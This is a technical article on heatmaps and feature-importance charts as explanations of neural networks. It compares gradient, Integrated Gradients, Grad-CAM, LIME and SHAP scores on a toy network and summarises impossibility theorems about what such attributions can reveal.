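# Heatmaps and feature-importance bar charts as explanations of neural networks, and their known limitations

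## How heatmaps and importance bar charts are made

Heatmaps and importance bar charts show which parts of an input a neural network's output depended on. A heatmap lays colour over the input, such as a photograph or a medical scan. An importance bar chart gives each input variable a bar whose length is its importance score. Both belong to explainable AI, research that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to the people who use or check them. A doctor may see a heatmap next to a model's diagnosis, and a developer may use one to look for faults in a model. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about how much these charts explain. Much of the argument is about what the scores are, because similar-looking charts can come from quite different calculations.

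The usual example is an image classifier, which takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs one score per class, such as "husky" or "sports car". A feature is any part of the input that can receive its own importance score, such as a pixel in an image, a word in a text or a column in a table. The network has layers of units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the results and a constant, and, in the most common design, outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This operation, max(0, z) for a sum z, is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and the unit's output is called its activation. A final function, softmax, converts the class scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

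Most methods explain the raw score of one class rather than its softmax probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) for using raw scores when generating images that maximise a class.

### Activations and attribution scores

The word heatmap is used for two different things. One is a

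 picture of a network's activations. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a layer slides many small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that is high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Colouring this grid and laying it over the image gives a heatmap. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) describes a tool that displays these grids layer by layer for a given image. Such a heatmap shows where units responded, but not whether the response raised, lowered or did not affect the class score. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* points out that averaging all of a layer's feature maps into one picture does not help, because the maps carry information about every class at once.

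Other heatmaps colour each feature by its attribution score, the number a method assigns to represent how much that feature contributed to one output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, presents a technique for finding what activates a given feature map. It also describes an experiment that covers patches of the image and records how the classifier's output changes. Only the second method, now known as occlusion, concerns the classifier's decision.

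There are many methods for computing attribution scores because one prediction can be divided among the features in many ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that each feature has an unknown score but there is only one prediction to divide, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Each method adds its own conditions to pick one set.

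A very small network is enough to show how the choices differ:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The inputs x₁ and x₂ can represent two signs of a disease, each ranging from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The output is 0 when both are absent, rises with either one, and stays at 1 once their sum reaches 1, so one fully present sign is enough for the diagnosis and the second adds nothing. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a network of this kind to illustrate saturation, where an output has levelled off and no longer changes with the features that produced it. In this example, the patient has both signs, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1.

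### Scores from the gradient

The gradient of the class score is the list of its slopes: for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman turned it into a heatmap. They run the image through the network, take the score S of the class in question, and send a signal backwards through the layers by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses, until it reaches the pixels. For feature i the score is

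gradientᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ, evaluated at the input itself.

One backward pass computes the whole map. The method uses the gradient because, close to one particular image, a complicated function behaves like a linear one, S(x) ≈ w·x + b, and the gradient is the list of weights w. At (1, 1) the toy network's output is flat, so both features get a score of 0. Those are the correct slopes, but they are useless to a doctor who wants to know what the diagnosis was based on, since the output would have been 0 without the two signs.

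Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The method therefore has a baseline, an input that stands for "feature absent". The user doesn't choose it, and Shrikumar and colleagues note that it is always all zeros. For a linear model without a constant term, the products add up exactly to the output. For the toy network, both products are 1 × 0, so saturation gives both inputs a score of zero, just as it does with the plain gradient.

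Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. An ordinary gradient stops at any ReLU that was inactive for this input. Guided Backpropagation stops there too, and in addition it discards the signal at any ReLU where the signal itself is negative. If R is the signal arriving from above and z is the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, the signal sent further down is

R if z > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise 0.

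*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced the rule and states that it computes an "imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true one. The resulting maps are much sharper than plain gradient maps. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a bright pixel has at least one path to the output along which every ReLU is active and every slope is positive. Wang and colleagues add that the method cannot identify features with a negative influence on the output.

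In the toy network, the only ReLU is inactive at (1, 1), so Guided Backpropagation gives both features a score of 0. The same function can be written as x₁ + x₂ − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). In this form, each feature has a direct route to the output, with slope 1, and a second route through an active ReLU, with slope −1. The true gradient adds the two slopes and is again 0, but Guided Backpropagation discards the negative route and gives each feature a score of 1. Its scores therefore depend on how the network is wired as well as on the function it computes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) also found that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

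*SmoothGrad* (2017) treats the speckle in gradient maps as noise and keeps the backward pass unchanged. It makes copies of the image, typically 50, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Averaging helps when the slope fluctuates from one point to the next, but it does little for the patient at (1, 1), because modest noise almost never moves that input back to the sloping part of the function.

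### Integrated Gradients

The slope at the input is zero in the toy network, but the slope on the way there was not. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built their method, Integrated Gradients, on that observation. The user chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, collects the gradient at every point on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has travelled:

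IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With the baseline (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). The slope for each feature is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the output levels off, and 0 after that. Each feature changes by 1 along the line and has an average slope of 0.5, so each scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). Integrated Gradients scores always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and completeness lets users check how close the approximation is. With ten steps, and the gradient at the corner taken as zero, each feature in the toy network gets only 0.4, for a total of 0.8. With a hundred steps the total is 0.98. Sundararajan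 and colleagues found that somewhere between 20 and 300 steps is usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the right total, and they advise users to compare the two figures and add steps if they disagree.

Integrated Gradients was designed to satisfy properties that its creators thought any attribution method should have. One is that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement. Another is that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same scores. The original paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method in its family that treats interchangeable features alike. Others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repairs the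 claims with four sets of conditions, each of which singles out the method within a stated class.

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, reaches a similar result in one backward pass. It records each unit's activation on a reference input, then propagates differences from those activations backward instead of slopes. On the toy network, with (0, 0) as the reference, it also gives 0.5 and 0.5. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a slightly older, related method, propagates the output score backward through the layers under a rule that conserves the total. In its basic form, it is equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor.

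### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM sits between the two kinds of heatmap, since it weights activations by gradients. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, on the view that units there respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects and still keep track of position. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map of that layer, with Z cells, and let y be the class score before softmax. The weight of each map is its average gradient,

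αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps with everything negative set to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The weights make the map specific to a class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog, whereas Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for both. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes, so readers cannot tell a region that counted against the class from one that had no effect.

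The toy network has no convolutional layer, but we can treat (x₁, x₂) as the two cells of a final feature map and f as the rest of the network. The average gradient at (1, 1) is then 0 and the heatmap is blank, so Grad-CAM can also suffer from saturation. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

### Scores from switching features off

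All the calculations so far require access to the network's interior. The alternative is to change the input and observe how the output changes. Occlusion does this by removing one feature or patch at a time, but it can miss features that matter. In the toy network, f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1, so removing either sign alone changes nothing and both score 0. To detect their effect, one has to remove them in combination.

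LIME does so at random. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first regroup the input into pieces that a person can grasp, words for a text and "super-pixels" (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) for an image. LIME then produces many copies of the input with some of the pieces missing. A missing word drops out of the text and a missing super-pixel turns grey. The model scores every copy, and LIME fits a linear formula g to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, it looks for the g that minimises

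Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is a copy, z′ the list of 1s and 0s recording which pieces it retains, π(z) a weight that shrinks with distance from the original, and Ω(g) a penalty that keeps the formula short, for instance ten super-pixels at most. The coefficients of g are the attribution scores.

In the toy case, the model returns 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the four copies. The exponential weighting of Ribeiro and colleagues, with Euclidean distance, gives the full input weight 1, each copy with one feature missing weight a, and the copy with both missing weight a². Least squares then gives each feature the score a/(1 + a), which is 0.5 if all copies count equally, 0.33 if a is 0.5, and 0.09 if a is 0.1. The width of the neighbourhood, a setting in the software, determines a, so changing it can move the score anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The fitted formula also need not match the model's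 output. With equal weights, it returns 1.25 for the full input, where the model returns 1.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in a set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i among d features is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

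summed over every set S that lacks i. The fraction looks forbidding but has a plain meaning. Let the features arrive one by one in a random order, note how much the output moves when feature i arrives, and average over all orders. In the toy network with baseline (0, 0), whichever sign arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

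Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted the Shapley value to machine learning under the name SHAP. They define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, so the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output. They prove that only one set of scores satisfies three conditions: the scores must have this sum (completeness), a missing feature must score 0, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

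The proof takes v as given, but computing v is the hard part in practice. Computing the expected output given the known feature values requires knowing how the features vary together. The common shortcut fills in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, which can substantially affect the result when they are correlated.

Exact Shapley values are often impractical to compute because they require the model's output for every subset of features. Twenty features have over a million subsets, and even an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression of the LIME type recovers the Shapley values exactly if it weights a copy with m of the M features present by (M − 1)/[C(M, m) × m × (M − m)], where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m features out of M. The weight is infinite at m = 0 and m = M, which forces the formula to match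 the model when no features are present and when all of them are. This version, Kernel SHAP, uses only a sample of the subsets, so it returns estimates. On the toy network, it fixes the constant at 0 and the total at 1, and by symmetry each score is 0.5, regardless of how the neighbourhood is defined.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree on the toy network, but not on every function. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input and so determines the output. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

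### Compared with what, and instead of what

The scores change if the baseline of the toy network moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which could represent a clinic where every patient already has the first sign. The output is now 1 at both the baseline and (1, 1), so there is no difference to divide between the inputs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give every input a score of 0, though the network and the patient are the same as before. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, work through a similar case with the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1). The scores are 0.5 and 0.5 from the baseline (0, 0), and 0 and 1 from (1, 0), and each pair is correct for its baseline.

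For images, the baseline is usually black. Integrated Gradients scales each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline, so black pixels score exactly 0, even if the model used a dog's black coat to identify its breed.

The methods measure different things. The results below are for the patient at (1, 1), using (0, 0) as the baseline where possible.

| Method | Question that the score answers | Scores at (1, 1) |
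|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How fast does the class score change if this feature changes slightly? | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | Judging by the slope here, how much of the score would go if this feature went to zero? | 0 and 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Does an all-positive, all-active path lead from this feature to the score? | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 with other wiring |
| Integrated Gradients | How does the change since the baseline divide if all features move together? | 0.5 and 0.5 |
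| Grad-CAM | Where did the feature maps that raise this class respond? | blank |
| LIME | Which linear formula best imitates the model on partial copies of this input? | from 0 to 0.5 each |
| SHAP | How much does the output move when this feature arrives, averaged over all orders? | 0.5 and 0.5 |

None of the methods in the table compares one class with another, though people often want that comparison. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls questions like "why husky?" pointwise and questions like "why husky and not shih-tzu?" contrastive. It counts Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients among the pointwise methods. It also distinguishes questions about a single class from questions about a group of classes. For example, fur texture may separate two breeds of dog without explaining why the model labels the animal a dog.

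Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear in the output being explained, so subtracting one output's scores from another's gives the contrastive scores. For example, if a rival disease has the output 0.8x₁, its scores at (1, 1) are 0.8 and 0. Subtracting these from the diagnosis's scores of 0.5 and 0.5 gives contrastive scores of −0.3 and 0.5. The first sign supports both diseases but supports the rival more strongly, so it counts against the diagnosis when the two are compared. A pointwise chart does not show this. Subtracting Grad-CAM maps does not generally give the contrastive map, because Grad-CAM has already removed the negative values from each one.

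A gradient heatmap for a class's softmax probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. The gradient of the probability is proportional to the gradient of the class score minus the probability-weighted average of the score gradients for all classes, including the class itself. The heatmap is therefore partly contrastive, comparing the class with a mixture of alternatives that is set by the model's probabilities rather than chosen by the user.

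### From scores to a picture

An attribution method returns a list of positive and negative numbers. Several steps turn the list into a picture, and each discards some information.

A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, and each gets its own score. To combine them, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman take the largest absolute value, while Sundararajan and colleagues add the three scores. A pixel that scores +2 for red, 0 for green and −2 for blue is therefore among the brightest in the picture under the first method and invisible under the second.

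Taking the absolute value of each score removes its sign, so evidence for the class and evidence against it look the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish this style from the "diverging" one, which uses different colours for positive and negative scores. The choice can matter to a specialist. Sundararajan and colleagues examined an eye scan that a network had graded for diabetic damage. They found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them, and inferred that the network was relying on the boundary. Absolute values would have hidden this pattern by making the lesions look solid.

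A few pixels usually have gradients far larger than the rest, and on an ordinary colour scale they make everything else look nearly black. *SmoothGrad* caps the values at the 99th percentile, which makes the map legible but hides how far the top one per cent stood out. Most software then rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1, so the map no longer shows the total of the scores. In the toy network, the input (1, 1) has scores of 0.5 and 0.5. The input (0.01, 0.01), which represents a patient with almost no sign of disease and gives an output of 0.02, has scores of 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing each pair by its own maximum makes both pictures show two features at full brightness. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that rescaling hides properties such as the scores of Integrated Gradients adding up to the output, but they doubt that this affects how people perceive the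 pictures. Still, readers can't tell from two rescaled heatmaps which prediction had the larger total score.

A Grad-CAM heatmap also has to be enlarged, because it has only one value for each cell of the last convolutional layer. That layer has 14 by 14 cells in VGG, an older image network, and 7 by 7 in ResNet-50, a common one that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Software stretches ResNet-50's 49 values over 50,176 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends each value smoothly into its neighbours. Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so a soft contour that seems to follow an animal's outline comes mostly from the interpolation. The unit behind each cell also depends on a far larger part of the image than that square.

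Colour is chosen last, and there is no standard. In one figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks evidence for the class in some panels and blue marks it in others. Sundararajan and colleagues use green for positive and red for negative on an eye scan, but red for positive and blue for negative on words. Some maps also multiply the scores by the image itself, which looks natural but can mislead. *SmoothGrad* warns that an edge in the photograph may appear in the heatmap even if the scores contain no edge, and that pixels with the value zero never appear. The paper also says, though, that multiplying makes sense if the aim is to divide the total score among the pixels, as gradient times input does.

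### Bar charts for one prediction and for many

A bar chart avoids most of these steps. A local chart, which explains a single prediction, has one bar per feature and often shows the sign by the bar's direction or colour. Ribeiro and colleagues drew an early example for a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. That accuracy was no cause for suspicion, but the bars showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

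The reader does not see how many features the chart leaves out. LIME limits the number of features in advance, and SHAP charts commonly display only the top ten or twenty.

A global chart ranks features over a whole dataset. *X-SHAP* (2020) describes the basic step, which is to average a feature's local contributions over many observations. In a plain average, however, positive and negative contributions cancel. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the feature's deviation from its mean. This score always averages to 0 over the data, however large the weight. Global charts therefore usually show the average of the absolute scores, which measures how far a feature typically moves the output, but not in which direction or whether it affects some groups of people differently from others.

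Permutation importance produces a bar chart that looks the same as a SHAP chart, but each bar shows how much worse the model's predictions become when one column of the dataset is shuffled, so that every row receives some other row's value. Unlike SHAP, this method uses the correct answers to compute its scores.

Suppose that the four inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common and that the toy network is right about all of them. The absolute SHAP scores of x₁, from the baseline (0, 0), are 0, 1, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.375. Shuffling x₁ changes the output only when x₂ is 0 and the new value of x₁ differs from the old one. This happens a quarter of the time, so the error rate rises from 0 to 25% and permutation importance is 0.25. If the correct answers are replaced with coin flips, the network is wrong half the time both before and after the shuffle, so permutation importance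 drops to 0. The SHAP bar stays at 0.375 because the network still relies on x₁ just as much, even though this no longer makes it more accurate.

The first number measures what a model uses, while the second is more useful for deciding which data are worth collecting. SAGE, a hybrid that Sarpong and Commey include in their survey as a borderline case, applies the Shapley formula to the model's performance instead of its output.

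### What the charts can truthfully report

Each of these scores is accurate about the model if the caption states everything the score depends on. For example, anyone with the model can verify the caption "From a black image to this one, the score for husky rose by 0.9, and these pixels account for 0.6 of the rise under Integrated Gradients." The calculation does not establish that the network "looked at the ears." Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they want researchers to publish the baseline, the treatment of missing features and the other settings with the chart. They also distinguish attribution from causation, since a score describes how a model's output relates to its inputs and does not by itself show what would happen to a patient if a doctor changed one of them.

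Within those limits, the scores can be useful. For example, completeness allows them to be summed over groups of features. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, Sundararajan and colleagues calculated that pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of one prediction and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, they noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical scores even though their neighbours differed, which should not happen. They traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs, so the network could not tell those atoms apart.

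## Proofs about what an attribution score can tell you

Completeness lets a user check that the scores for one prediction add up. It does not show what the model would do with a slightly different input, which is often what people want to know. A loan applicant may wonder whether a higher income would change the decision, and a developer may wonder whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail to beat random guessing on such questions, even when the scores are computed perfectly.

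### The user's question as a choice between two hypotheses

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. One is completeness, here with an average over baselines:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where X is a random draw from the baseline inputs. The other is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then feature j must get the same score as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

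Together they leave a method no freedom on models of this additive kind. The function fⱼ has only one feature, so completeness gives that feature the entire difference:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

Any complete and linear method must return this number, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

Bilodeau and colleagues then turn the user's question into a statistical test of how the model behaves while feature j stays within a chosen distance δ of its present value. Some users suspect that a feature is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a watermark. For them, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant in this range, and the alternative is that it varies noticeably. Other users want recourse, which means changes a person could make to get a better outcome. For them, the two hypotheses are that the output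 rises as the feature increases and that it falls.

The user sees only the scores and applies some rule to them, such as "a score above 0.1 means the model uses this feature." The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it reports an effect when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it reports none when there is none. Each figure is for the model on which the rule does worst, because the user doesn't know which model they have. Someone who ignores the scores and reports an effect with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear scores can have a sum above 1.

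### The same score for opposite behaviour

A model with one feature is enough to see the problem. Let

f(x) = x² − x

and suppose that the input is x = 1 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The output at the input is 0. At the two baselines it is 1.44 and −0.16, which average 0.64. The score is therefore 0 − 0.64 = −0.64, whether it comes from SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any other complete method. A user would naturally read the negative bar as a sign that x should be lower. But the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = 1, so raising x raises the output. At 0.9, 1 and 1.1, the outputs are −0.09, 0 and 0.11.

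The score is correct, since the output at 1 is 0.64 lower than the average output on the baseline. But it compares the output at 1 with outputs at distant points, so it shouldn't be treated as information about nearby ones.

The proof relies on this distance. Suppose the user cares about values of x between 0.9 and 1.1. Someone could add a narrow tent-shaped bump to the function that peaks at x = −0.8 and is zero outside the interval from −1 to −0.6. This takes only three extra ReLU units. If the bump has height c, the average output on the baseline rises by c/2 and the score falls by c/2, but the function doesn't change between 0.9 and 1.1. Since c can be any positive or negative number, the score can take any value.

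The table shows the tent height needed to give three quite different functions the same score at x = 1.

| Behaviour near x = 1 | For a score of −0.64 | For a score of 0 | For a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (x² − x) | no tent | −1.28 | −3.28 |
| Flat (0 everywhere but the tent) | 1.28 | no tent | −2 |
| Falling (1 − x) | −0.72 | −2 | −4 |

Suppose the user reports an effect with probability p when the score is −0.64. This is correct with probability p for the rising function, so the worst-case sensitivity is at most p. The flat function has the same score, but there the user is correct with probability 1 − p, which limits the worst-case specificity to at most 1 − p. The sum of sensitivity and specificity therefore cannot exceed 1. With more features, the same argument applies to each one separately, because linearity lets the additive parts of the model change one at a time.

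This construction relies on two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions, which holds for ordinary ReLU networks. Second, the baseline must put some of its weight outside the window the user cares about, because the tent has to go there. A black baseline image usually meets this condition, because most pixels in a photograph are far from black. If all the baseline values lay inside the window, the scores would carry some information. For example, a function that is constant throughout the window would have to score 0.

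### What happened with trained networks

Training might not produce functions with tents, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on real data. They repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features, and compared the scores with how each network behaved. The two tasks were recourse (whether the output rises or falls with the feature) and spurious features (whether the output is flat or varies with the feature).

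Bilodeau and colleagues report recourse results for Wine Quality, a table of wines and their ratings, and spurious-feature results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On both datasets, the sensitivity and specificity of SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to those of random guessing. Their accuracy was sometimes above 50%, but no better than guessing can achieve when one answer is more common. For example, if 80% of the features have a flat effect, always guessing "flat" is right 80% of the time.

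These results matter more than the proof to someone with an ordinary trained network, because the researchers did not design the networks to make the scores fail. But they tested only particular windows, features and architectures.

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because their scores need not sum to the change from the baseline. In the example above, the gradient is 1, which has the right sign. SmoothGrad also gives 1, because the noise it adds on either side of the input cancels out. A version of LIME that varies x symmetrically around 1 would also fit a line with slope 1. For a column in a table, these methods come closer than SHAP to answering the recourse question, as long as the slope stays about the same across the values the person can reach.

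Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are less reliable for telling whether a feature matters at all. With f(x) = (x − 1)², the slope at x = 1 is 0, and the slopes on the two sides cancel when SmoothGrad or LIME averages them. All three methods would therefore score the feature 0, even though moving it in either direction changes the output. In images, a gradient also describes a tiny change to one pixel, whereas a watermark covers many pixels and the developer wants to know what happens when they all change at once. LIME comes closer if one of its super-pixels matches the watermark, because it then measures the effect of covering the watermark.

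### Guiding a person and staying stable

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves the limit stated in its title. The theorem covers every method that returns one score per feature, however it computes the scores, so it also applies to new methods designed for recourse and not bound by completeness.

They ask for two things. First, the scores should guide people. A person at x can change their features by a distance of at most δ and is satisfied if the benefit reaches some threshold τ. Wherever a satisfactory point y is within reach, the scores must point towards one:

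φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0

Fokkema and colleagues call this recourse sensitivity. The requirement is lenient because any successful direction will do and the length of the score vector doesn't matter. If no satisfactory point is within reach, the scores can be anything. The other requirement, robustness, is that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the scores, so that similar people get similar advice. Formally, φ must be continuous. Their theorem is that, under mild conditions on what people want and what they can change, there is always a continuous model for which no method meets both requirements.

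The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Someone at x = 1 can move right to 3, where the output is 9, but moving left doesn't help because the output at −1 is the same as at 1. The score at 1 must therefore be positive, to point right. By symmetry, the score at −1 must be negative. Between −0.75 and 0.75, both directions work, so either sign is correct. But if the scores are continuous, they must pass through zero somewhere in that range. A person at that point gets no direction, even though moving either way would work.

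SmoothGrad shows the conflict on f(x) = x², where its score is 2x, which is continuous but equals 0 at x = 0. For Integrated Gradients, Fokkema and colleagues use f(x) = e^(−x²) with the baseline at 0, and suppose that a person wants to lower the output. The score is e^(−x²) − 1, which is never positive. It correctly points left when x is negative, but it also points left when x is far to the right, where the person would have to cross the peak before the output fell below its current value.

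Their example with images is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. The model measures this by squaring the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. The researchers applied plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which give the same result for this model, along with SHAP and two versions of LIME. One rejected picture already had some contrast. The gradient methods and LIME with automatically chosen super-pixels showed how to increase it, while SHAP and LIME with hand-made regions did not. For the other rejected picture, every method gave all pixels the same value, which was 0 for the gradient methods, very small and negative for SHAP, and large and positive for LIME with hand-made regions. None of these maps would help the user, because making all the pixels lighter or darker together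 doesn't change the contrast, whereas darkening only the background would have been enough.

How much this matters depends on what a user will give up. Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, since the purpose of recourse is to help people reach a better outcome. Counterfactual explanations, which present a nearby input that gets the desired result, always satisfy recourse sensitivity if they find the nearest one. However, they can change abruptly when the input changes only slightly. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it, a person near the centre who moves slightly to the other side of it will find that the nearest accepted input is now in the opposite direction.

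For a model that sorts people into a preferred class and a rejected one, points with more than one nearest exit have zero total area or volume. Fokkema and colleagues argue that these points still matter because people near one could find someone similar to themselves who was given very different advice. Their more promising suggestion is to report the whole set of successful directions rather than one. For f(x) = x² at 0, the explanation would be "either raise x or lower it", which a single heatmap or bar chart cannot express.

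### How far the proofs reach

Both theorems are worst-case results. They prove that bad models exist but don't estimate how often training produces them. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which has similar proofs about feature visualizations (images generated to show what a unit responds to), acknowledges this gap. Its counterexamples are simple functions that training could plausibly find, but working out how likely they are would require a detailed theory of which functions training on real data produces. Developing that theory would mean solving some very large open problems. The attribution theorems leave the same gap, which experiments on trained networks only partly fill.

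The conclusion changes if the models are restricted to linear ones. For a linear model, every complete and linear method gives a feature the same score as SHAP does, its weight times its deviation from the average. A user who knows the feature's value and its baseline average can divide the score by the difference between them to recover the weight exactly, unless the difference is 0. With the weight, the user can answer both the recourse and the spurious-feature questions for any input. The bar on its own can still mislead, because its sign can differ from the weight's. If income has a weight of 2 and the applicant's income is 3 units below average, the bar is −6, although a higher income would help.

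Fokkema and colleagues also show that their theorem does not apply to some models. If people can change any of their features, one such model is a classifier whose accepted inputs form a convex set. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so each person has a unique nearest accepted point, which moves smoothly as their features change. Linear classifiers and classifiers with a concave score meet this condition, but few realistic neural networks would.

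*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) gives a more general account of what the user must know in advance. Within a class of functions that the model might belong to, it compares the functions that make the same prediction as the model at the input with those that also have the same explanation there. The explanation is informative if the second set is less flexible than the first. The paper measures flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well, on average, the best function in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on randomly chosen points.

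By this standard, a gradient combined with the prediction is fully informative about a linear model, since only one linear function fits both. The gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny wiggle at the input can produce any slope without affecting predictions elsewhere. It is also uninformative if the model is nearly linear but can have small, steep wiggles. So even a method that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover can give the user no information about the model beyond the input point.

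SHAP scores depend on much more of the input space than a gradient does, but they too can be uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove this for decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP's scores at an input depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can confine its other predictions to boxes small enough to avoid all those points, which lets it fit almost anything elsewhere without changing the scores. The result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, which is surprising because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models.

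The positive results depend on similar limits. SHAP is informative for trees with a known maximum depth. Gradients are informative if the slope and the rate at which it changes both have known bounds. They are also informative for a larger class of models if the explanation includes a guarantee that the gradient varies slowly within a stated distance of the input. Such a guarantee would be useful to include with a heatmap, but someone has to verify it. "Informative" is a weak standard here, because any reduction in flexibility counts, however small.

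### Disputes about the axioms

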